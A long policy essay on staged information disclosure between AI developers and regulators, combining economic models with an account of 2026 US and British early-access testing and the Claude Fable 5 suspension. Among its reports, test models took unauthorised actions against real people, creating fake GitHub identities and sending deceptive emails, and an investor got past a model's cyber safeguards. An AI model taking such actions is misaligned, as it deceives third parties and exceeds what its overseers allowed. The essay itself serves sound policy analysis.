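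Disagreement is a much weaker argument for staging than holdup is. The firewall seller captures the tests' full value to the buyer, leaving him no better off than if he had bought none. Adding periods also doesn't change how much he eventually learns. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez therefore find that an official who favoured the buyer, and whose beliefs lay between the buyer's and the seller's, would prefer a single sale. In some cases the official would ban free samples. An AI regulator that could get all the information at once, on the same terms, should likewise refuse to receive it in stages. Stages help the regulator when a developer would otherwise disclose nothing.

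Both models also have a seller who cares only about payment, not about what the buyer does with the information. A developer probably cares most about what the regulator does with it, and so may slow its disclosures for reasons unrelated to holdup. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* is about a decision-maker who chooses when to act and relies on test information from an agent who wants the action to come late. The agent can persuade the decision-maker to wait even if he can't commit to future disclosures. If he wants a long delay, he releases information gradually. A developer that hopes to postpone a restriction could do the same, with each instalment giving the regulator a reason to wait for the next.

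### Whether the steps should grow or shrink

In the instalment model, the steps shrink because the buyer's temptation to default is known and the value of what remains keeps falling. A seller who doesn't know what kind of buyer it faces has a reason to start with small steps and make them larger. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models partners who are unsure of each other's intentions and jointly decide how much to risk over time. They start with low stakes and raise them as they learn. Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that two well-meaning partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic each is about the other at first.

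Starting with a small disclosure can make a developer willing to share information it would otherwise withhold. In the one-shot disclosure game, the developer gains 3 from a measured response and loses 5 from excessive restriction. If it thinks there is an even chance that the regulator is fair, sharing everything at once is worth −1 on average, so it would say nothing. Suppose instead that it first shares something that carries a fifth of the stakes, and that an unfair regulator overreacts immediately. The developer then risks losing 1 for the chance of gaining 3, so sharing is worth +1 on average. It would be willing to start if it thought the chance of a fair regulator was above one in four, compared with five in eight for sharing everything at once.

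But an unfair regulator may wait before it restricts. In the same game, the regulator receives 5 from restriction and 4 from a measured response. If it restricts at the first step, it gets a fifth of 5, which is 1. If it gives a measured response at first and restricts after the second step, it gets 0.8 + 4 = 4.8. It therefore waits, the developer learns nothing from its good behaviour, and sharing is worth −0.2 on average. With only two steps and no loss from delay, an unfair regulator would restrict at the first step only if that step carried at least five sixths of the stakes, which would leave the developer very little protection.

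Xu (2021), in *A model of gradual information disclosure*, considers a financial expert with valuable information that she can use inefficiently on her own or disclose to an investor in parts. An aligned investor always cooperates, while a biased one may betray her after any disclosure. Both lose from delay. The expert's strategy depends on how likely she thinks the investor is to be aligned. If that probability is below a low cut-off, she keeps all the information for her own use. If it is above a high cut-off, she discloses everything at once. In between, she discloses gradually, and a biased investor either betrays her along the way or cooperates long enough to win her confidence. If she discovers that he is biased, she uses the remaining information herself.

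Xu is less hopeful than Watson about very suspicious partners because of the low cut-off. The expert has another use for her information, and she loses money by waiting. A developer has a similar alternative, since it can use a model internally and tell the regulator only what the law requires. Where trust is very low, splitting a disclosure into smaller parts may not be enough to get it started.

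Xu also finds that a deadline can help, which bears on the problem of release day. Suppose the expert commits to disclosing everything that remains on a set date, even if she is still unsure whether the investor is biased. A biased investor is then less likely to betray her before that date, because he wants to receive the final disclosure. For an expert with moderate trust, this benefit outweighs the greater risk at the end. If she can commit to the whole schedule, the biased investor cooperates until the last period, and she rewards him with the final disclosure even though he will probably misuse it.

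The order should therefore depend on the source of the developer's doubt about the regulator. If the agency is new and has no record, the developer has a lot to learn about it and can do so at little risk through small early disclosures. It has less to learn about an established agency whose officials face well-known political pressure, so it does better to make the larger disclosures early, while it still has something to withhold. Many relationships will involve both kinds of doubt. The steps might then grow while the developer is learning about the regulator and shrink towards the end, unless it comes to trust the regulator enough to disclose the rest. After a change of officials, the developer would return to small steps, even if the previous officials had behaved well for years.

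### When good news raises the requirement

In these models the seller has an incentive to prove good news, but the ratchet effect can remove it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole formally analyzed the effect in 1985. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) discusses a commercial version in which firms use information about consumers to set prices, so consumers want compensation before they share that information. A developer might also want compensation before showing how cheaply it can make a model safe.

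Suppose a developer has found a way to make its safeguards much harder to break for $1 million a year. Other developers would have to spend $6 million for the same protection. The regulator requires only basic safeguards because it believes stronger ones are expensive for everyone. To encourage stronger safeguards, it offers a faster review, worth $3 million, to any developer that installs them.

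The developer that does so gains $2 million in the first year. But the regulator now knows what the safeguard costs, and requires it of that developer from the second year on, without any further reward. Over n years the developer's total, in millions, is

3 − n

This comes to +1 over two years, 0 over three and −2 over five. Staying quiet costs nothing, so a developer that expects the requirement to apply for more than three years in all hides its discovery, even if the safeguard would be worth $4 million a year to the public.

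A larger reward helps only up to a point. A reward of $9 million would be enough for eight years. But a developer that had to spend $6 million on the safeguard would then gain $3 million in the first year, and might withdraw its model before the new requirement applied. Installing the safeguard would therefore no longer prove that it was cheap. The regulator could instead promise to leave the requirement alone for several years, but this promise is hard to believe because the regulator will have a good public reason to break it once it knows the true cost.

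The calculation changes if the tougher requirement covers everyone. The developer still pays $1 million a year, but its rivals pay $6 million, and the advantage over them may be worth more than the cost. A developer with an unusually cheap safeguard may even ask for a stricter rule. The regulator should then check whether others can get the safeguard at a reasonable price, since the only firm offering evidence would benefit from the rule.

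Staging makes the ratchet worse because every disclosure gives the regulator another chance to raise the requirement for the next. A developer's threat to stop disclosing is weak, since the regulator needs to learn the cost only once. The regulator could partly fix this by setting the requirements for a model before disclosures about it begin, and letting those disclosures affect only the requirements for later models. A developer that releases models often would still have reason to hide information.

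### What silence tells the regulator

If silence looks bad enough, a regulator may not need to offer much in return for disclosure. This is the unravelling argument, which Grossman and Milgrom each made in 1981. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and can prove it at no cost. If the regulator treated silent developers as average, those with scores above 50 would disclose. The silent ones would then average 25, so everyone above 25 would disclose too. This continues until every developer with a score above zero discloses, and only a developer with a score of zero is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent.

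Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if a firm may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a developer has not run the test, and an untested developer cannot prove that it is untested. Some silent developers are then untested and would score 50 on average, while the others are hiding lower scores. In this example, the regulator ends up treating a silent developer as if it had scored 33, and any developer with a lower score stays silent. A quarter of all developers are untested and another quarter are hiding bad results, and the regulator cannot tell them apart.

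The calculation gives a general rule. If q is the chance that a developer has no result, the regulator reads silence as a score of

100 × √q / (1 + √q)

Because of the square root, even a small share of untested developers lets many others hide low scores. If only one developer in a hundred is untested, those with scores below 9 can still hide them. Requiring developers to say which tests they have run, even if they keep the results private for now, stops those with low scores from passing as untested. But a developer may then avoid running a test if withholding the result would hurt it enough. The regulator may therefore have to require certain tests as well as a list of those run.

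Staged disclosure creates a new excuse of the same kind. When the next disclosure doesn't arrive, the regulator can't tell whether the exchange broke down for outside reasons or the next result was poor. If a breakdown that looks just like a refusal has a one-in-four chance of happening, the arithmetic is the same as for the untested developer, and the developer hides scores below 33. An unstable relationship therefore forces the instalments to be smaller and also makes it easier to conceal bad news between them.

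Silence looks worse the longer it lasts. In *Disclosing a Random Walk* (2024), a study of firms whose value keeps changing, the market price drifts down between disclosures because investors read no news as bad news. A regulator would presumably grow suspicious of a silent developer in the same way, though it should do so more slowly if the developer is waiting for the regulator's own late reply.

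Penalties for hiding bad news can turn silence into a good sign. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies firms that risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose unfavourable information. A firm with bad news then has a reason to disclose it, so silence becomes more reassuring, and firms publish less good news. Marinovic and Varas argue that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get firms to disclose information, particularly when it is proprietary. The case for applying this to AI is fairly good, provided the penalty is for concealment and not for the bad result itself. If both were punished, a developer would have as much to fear from reporting a bad result as from hiding it.

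### Choosing the flattering parts

A developer that discloses in stages can usually choose some of what it reveals first, which lets it mislead without saying anything false. Suppose it has run four safety tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 100. A single test averages 50, but the best of four averages 80. If the developer shows only its best result and the regulator believes there was only one test, the model will look much safer than it is. A regulator that knows there were four tests will ask about the other three.

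Gao and Lu (2024) examine voluntary disclosure by investors when, as in Dye's model, the market is unsure how much they know. An investor may disclose one piece of evidence and selectively withhold later ones, so that a truthful report leaves the market misinformed. A developer could do the same with a summary of its best results, getting a favourable response before the difficult ones are due. The summary has to describe all the tests, including unfinished ones, for the regulator to judge what it hasn't been shown.

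The two sides can limit this by agreeing on the tests and the order of disclosure before anyone knows the results. The developer may still stop after the third item, but everyone knows what the fourth would have been. Such a list weakens the developer's protection, since stopping just before an important test will look like an admission even if the regulator's conduct was the real reason. The list also has to leave room for new tests, because the most important finding may come from one that nobody had thought of when the list was written.

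### What an intermediary can and cannot do

An intermediary can hold the whole record while the regulator receives only part of it, which helps with several of these problems. The intermediary can confirm that a test took place without revealing the score, so a developer cannot pretend that no test was done. It can check that a summary is representative. It can also report that a safeguard meets the requirement without revealing the cost, so the regulator cannot use that figure to raise the requirement.

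It can also make each side's move depend on the other's, as the third party who held the firm's deposit did. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson et al., 2025) proposes doing this with a computer program. An inventor and an investor each appoint an AI agent, and the agents meet inside a trusted execution environment, an area of computer hardware that outsiders can't read or alter. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the agents can inspect the invention freely. If they agree on terms, the system releases the details and the payment commitment together, and if they don't, nothing leaves the environment.

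In Stephenson and colleagues' model, this can remove holdup completely if the invention is worth no more than the hardware can secure. For more valuable inventions, disclosing part of the idea is still better than disclosing none. They also find that a cap on spending and a minimum acceptable offer preserve most of the benefit when agents sometimes pay or disclose the wrong amount. *Conditional Recall* (2025) is more cautious, noting that it is difficult to ensure compliance and prevent leaks even with arrangements of this kind.

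The system would suit a regulator less well than an investor. A program can release a payment, but it can't issue a fair decision on a regulator's behalf unless the law lets the regulator bind itself beforehand. It could more easily give the developer something smaller in return, such as a confirmed test slot or a certificate that a safeguard met a published standard. A regulator also learns something from a failed negotiation, even if only that the developer declined to proceed. An investor who is refused an invention can look elsewhere, but a regulator will want to know why the developer declined and may have the power to find out.

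The developer's problem also remains if the intermediary is a person or an organisation, because the developer now has to trust the intermediary instead of the regulator. That is easier if the intermediary has no power to punish and a long record of keeping confidences. NASA has served as such an intermediary for American pilots who report safety problems. But an intermediary that charges for its services has its own interests. Bergemann and Bonatti show that in markets for consumer data, an intermediary can profit even from trade that reduces total welfare. If developers choose and pay the intermediary, it may be reluctant to deliver verdicts that lose it customers.

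The intermediary must also know what to do when it finds something dangerous. If it keeps everything confidential, the regulator will not learn about a model that gives real help with a biological weapon. If it reports whatever alarms it, developers will treat it as another regulator. Before the intermediary sees any evidence, the developer and the regulator therefore have to specify which findings it must pass on. They may well disagree, since a developer that expects little harm will want a shorter list than the regulator.

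## Early government access to unreleased models in the United States and Britain

The American government first got early information about advanced AI models by requiring developers to report it. In October 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. His order covered any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From early 2024 these developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finished it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the requirement after about a year.

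The reports covered both capabilities and safety investments, and developers got nothing specific in return. Holdup matters less when reporting is mandatory, but this requirement came from a presidential order, so the next president could revoke it on his first day.

### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing began before the compulsory reports ended. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. The institute would have access to major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers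 to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

Under these agreements, developers let government testers use a model rather than only read a report about it. Testers can look for dangers the developer missed, and they don't have to rely on the results it chooses to share. The May agreements allow testing both before and after release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A public model normally refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing that version mostly measures its refusals. With the safeguards off, testers can see what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the weights.

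An unguarded model is also about the most sensitive thing a developer can share. If it gets an alarming score, officials may restrict a product that is much safer in the form customers would use, so testers need to try both versions. The tests themselves can also do harm. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and switched off important filters against cyber misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI published the findings, so both developers got bad press from tests they had allowed.

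In return, developers get their models tested by people who may know more than their own staff about weapons and state hacking. They can use the findings immediately, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when government testers got past their filters. But this testing does little for a developer that mainly fears another part of the government will restrict its model.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), involved more of the government in early access. It provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose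 those partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from public release as news reports often say, so the public may have to wait longer. The length was a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

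Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified benchmark of its cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. The threshold is also classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore have to disclose something about its model just to learn whether the framework applies. It gets a useful answer in return, but can hardly check it. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that gave real help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's definition.

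The order makes access subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and the government's use of the model. Part of this protection has some legal force, because federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. That law does much less to stop one agency from passing its findings to another agency that wants to restrict the model.

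Under section 3(c), the section on the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies already have, and later that month the government used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer whose 30-day review took 60 days could not rely on the order in court.

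The order also changed who receives the information. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the framework, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. A developer that had spent nearly two years learning how far it could trust CAISI now had to learn the same about three other agencies. Under Watson's model, that is a reason to return to small disclosures.

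### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. According to Nolan, the companies at the review agreed to it.

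Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees.

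If that limit applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan thinks it does, the developer would lose research progress as well as sales during the thirty days of restricted use. But the limit would also address harm from models before their release, which a rule about release misses. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during tests that summer, and an unreleased model was involved.

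Officials also asked for models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense for testing, because results from an early version may not hold for the finished one. But it works poorly for staged disclosure, because nearly all the disclosure then happens in one step just before release, when delay hurts the developer most. The order allows more steps, since a developer can ask about a model it is still building, see how officials answer, and then decide what else to share.

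Neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose who takes part or what the reviews find. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had confirmed one submission, GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". His comment suggests that OpenAI got something useful from the review, although the company also has good reason to speak well of officials it will need again.

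Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the lawsuit the group filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

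There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise tune their models to score just below the threshold. The case is weaker for the framework, which the June order did not classify. Secrecy also makes the government's promises less believable, because officials who break the rules with one developer risk little of their reputation if other developers can't tell. A small company that wasn't at the meeting also doesn't know what it would get for coming forward.

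### What a window before release can buy

Besides informing the government, early access is meant to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers can use the same model. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs the vulnerabilities it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one. Letting the bank use the model first gives it a defensive window to remove vulnerabilities before an attack begins.

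A simpler, invented example shows how much the length of the window can matter. Suppose the bank's software has ten vulnerabilities. Each day of early access gives the bank a 5 per cent chance of finding and repairing any given vulnerability. After release, the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of exploiting each one that remains. A breach costs $100 million, and each day of delay costs the public $1 million in lost benefits.

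| Window | Vulnerabilities left, on average | Chance of a breach | Expected cost of breach and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 65% | $65 million |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 39% | $53 million |
| 30 days | 2.1 | 20% | $50 million |
| 90 days | 0.1 | 1% | $91 million |

With the numbers chosen here, 30 days is the best of the periods discussed in Washington. Immediate release would be better than any waiting period if delay cost $3 million a day, and 90 days would be the best of the four periods if it cost $100,000 a day.

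The benefit of the window also depends on how hard the bank searches. If it searched half as hard, so that its daily chance of finding each vulnerability was 2.5 per cent, a 30-day window would leave a 38 per cent chance of a breach, about the same as 14 days of full effort. In Gans's model, liability for harm determines how hard the bank works. Full liability isn't always best, because an attacker who expects rapid repairs will hurry, and the bank's extra spending may then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window keeps the model from the attacker while the bank works, so it generally justifies higher liability, and with a long enough window full liability is best. But a long window also delays the model's benefits for everyone else, so a shorter window with partial liability can be better. Depending on the harm, spending and delay involved, the best policy may be to withhold the model,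 stage access to it or release it immediately. Gans derives these results for a bank that starts with little exposure.

The June order provides a window for early access but imposes no liability on an agency or trusted partner that gets a model early and does little with it. A bank has its own reasons to avoid a breach, but it may not consider the harm to its customers or to other banks. Gans's reasoning suggests that the government would get more from 30 days of early access if partners had to show what they had repaired.

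Who receives early access also matters. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected firms early use of Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that independent researchers, who look for vulnerabilities in return for rewards, did not get access and had to use considerably weaker public models. A firm outside such a programme may get the model on the same day as its attackers. It then benefits from the delay before public release only if a participant repairs software that the firm also uses.

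The window is mostly a cost to the developer, which loses sales while defenders get the protection. The developer may gain indirectly if fewer people misuse its model or if the trusted partners become paying customers, but the window itself is something it gives the government rather than a reward it receives for disclosing.

### What officials did with early access

In July 2026 the White House required OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to government-approved organisations before other customers, according to *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that is largely about the American outlet's reporting. The article attributes the demand to worries about whether the model could be used safely, but it is brief and relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, the government decided who got the model first a month after an executive order that disclaimed any licensing power, and before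 it had finished the voluntary framework.

A staggered launch is roughly the best policy in many cases under Gans's model, so the demand may have been sensible. It is much harder to say whether the demand was holdup. Under the test proposed earlier, that depends on whether officials applied a rule that both sides would have accepted beforehand, but no such rule existed in July. When OpenAI shared the model, it could not have known which findings would lead to a staggered release.

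Britain's AISI, set up in 2023, routinely tests models before release by agreement with their developers. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported a second intervention, in which the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first.

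The official also said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the companies had not applied it consistently. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that model was available only to a set of American organisations. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says the Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release.

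The episode lasted less than three weeks in public, but it exposed a weakness in arrangements with more than one government. AISI's access became uncertain because of a decision in another country, even though AISI had done nothing to lose the developers' trust and they apparently still wanted its findings. In the instalment model, this is a breakdown for outside reasons, which AISI can do little to make less likely. A delay at AISI also left the developers without some of their best outside testers. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

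### The pledges of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could follow a model throughout training instead of seeing it only in the month before release. They could report gradually and act as intermediaries between the company and the government. But the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access and drop their evaluations. A developer that can remove an evaluator is most likely to do so when the evaluator finds something serious.

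The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, deals mainly with oversight inside each company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. CNA reported that, at a meeting with officials in December, the companies said they aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the same date.

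In the accord's four layers, the auditors report to the company's board, not to the government. The accord could still help a regulator later, because a company with an auditor's report can share it, and a company without one can't easily claim that its safeguards work. But the auditors' findings would be hard to compare. The accord neither names a common auditor nor requires a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

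The companies plan to work on this themselves by meeting regularly to set standards and best practices. An industry standards body could help disclosure by agreeing on tests in advance. But it could also set standards that its members already meet, because six large companies have little reason to choose tests that would embarrass all of them. Smaller developers are not represented.

Federal agencies issued their own voluntary guidance in October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices, including notifying the government, for cases in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. Such notification would move some disclosures to well before release, when the developer has no product ready for review.

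None of this requires a developer to explain how it uses AI to build more AI, though the proposal that Americans for Responsible Innovation made in October would. Such information is hard to get from testing a nearly finished model, because it concerns how people and machines worked together over many months. It is also commercially sensitive. A compulsory rule has one advantage over a voluntary scheme, because a developer that disclosed alone would give its rivals information and get none back.

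### How far developers can rely on the returns

The benefits of early access that developers can rely on most are those they can use immediately, such as advice on repairing a safeguard. This is probably much of the reason testing by agreement has survived a change of president, a renegotiation and two name changes at CAISI, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026.

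Promises about what officials will do later are much weaker, because the people who make them may not stay. Associated Press reports that CAISI's director was fired within days of his appointment in April 2026, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd raised reports that officials had directed it to do so (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A developer may welcome less publicity, but it also loses a credible public statement that its model did well.

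By a rough count, the government changed the terms three times in the 26 months between August 2024 and October 2026: it renegotiated the first agreements, moved the lead on early access to other agencies, and asked developers to hold models back from AISI. If such changes came at random at that rate, a developer that submitted a model every three months would have a little under a one in three chance of seeing the terms change between submissions. The chance of cooperation breaking down is lower, because none of the three changes ended it. Still, the rate of change suggests that developers should discount any return due more than a few months after a submission.

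Developers have nevertheless continued to take part, though they may do so because they fear the consequences of refusing rather than because they trust the government's promises. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". A company that has seen a rival's model suspended may hand over its own because refusing looks dangerous. It will then tend to give officials little beyond what they ask for, but a regulator that depends on developers' private knowledge needs them to volunteer more.

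A statute could make several of the returns more reliable by setting a deadline for each review, specifying the findings that justify a delay, requiring officials to give reasons and letting a developer challenge them in court. Congress could change such a law, but not as quickly as a president can replace an executive order. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, where outsiders could more easily see whether officials kept their word. A good law on testing would still leave a large gap unless it also settled when officials may use the findings under other powers, such as export controls.

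## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on public sale for three days.

### What officials knew before the launch

Anthropic had been working with the government on models of this kind since the spring. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, could find unknown software vulnerabilities and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to release to the public and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms, then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies. Anthropic later gave officials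 a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it.

Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, this damaged trust, partly because the administration suspected one addition, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Anthropic had previously widened access in steps that officials could respond to, but it told them about these additions only after making them. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

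Anthropic and the US government were already on poor terms. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's directive, finding that the government appeared to be punishing Anthropic rather than addressing a real security concern.

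On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

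All these claims come from Anthropic's side, and the last two aren't equivalent. Officials who raised no objection may not have made a decision. The June executive order was a week old, and the review process it called for did not yet exist. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that Anthropic's decision to launch without waiting for that process probably annoyed the administration.

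### From Amazon's report to the order

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 within days of the launch and found a way past some of its cyber safeguards. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon did this on its own initiative, since a source told Politico that the government had asked for the company's feedback on the model.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. Axios reports that Amazon also shared its written findings with officials, and that at least five other companies called the administration that evening and the next morning. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan describe Anthropic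 telling officials about the weakness before Amazon did. Officials seem to have first heard of it from Amazon, though Anthropic had at most two days to tell them and thought the finding minor.

Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Someone familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

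The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5.21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models worldwide.

Anthropic could hardly have foreseen this from the published rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order.

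### What each side said about the risk

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no such threat because they had not passed the level set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Officials described this threshold only after they had acted.

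Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and the company had said at launch that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models over every narrow failure would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

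Anthropic also reproduced Amazon's findings with weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

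Anthropic ran these comparisons itself. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's account of their view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter backing Anthropic.

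Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, made the finding sound milder than it was. It mentioned only minor vulnerabilities, and Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until its 30 June account. In a post in early July, the company listed writing exploits among the high-risk uses that Fable's filters are meant to block, so officials had some reason to see a failure of the safeguards, even if it did little harm.

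Mishcon de Reya sees a contradiction between Anthropic's claim that its models were exceptionally dangerous and its later claim that the bypass revealed nothing special. Both claims can be true if Fable's safeguards held back the dangerous abilities and the bypass reached only ordinary ones. But an official who had taken no part in the testing would have had to take Anthropic's word for that, and Anthropic had just enlarged its partner list without asking.

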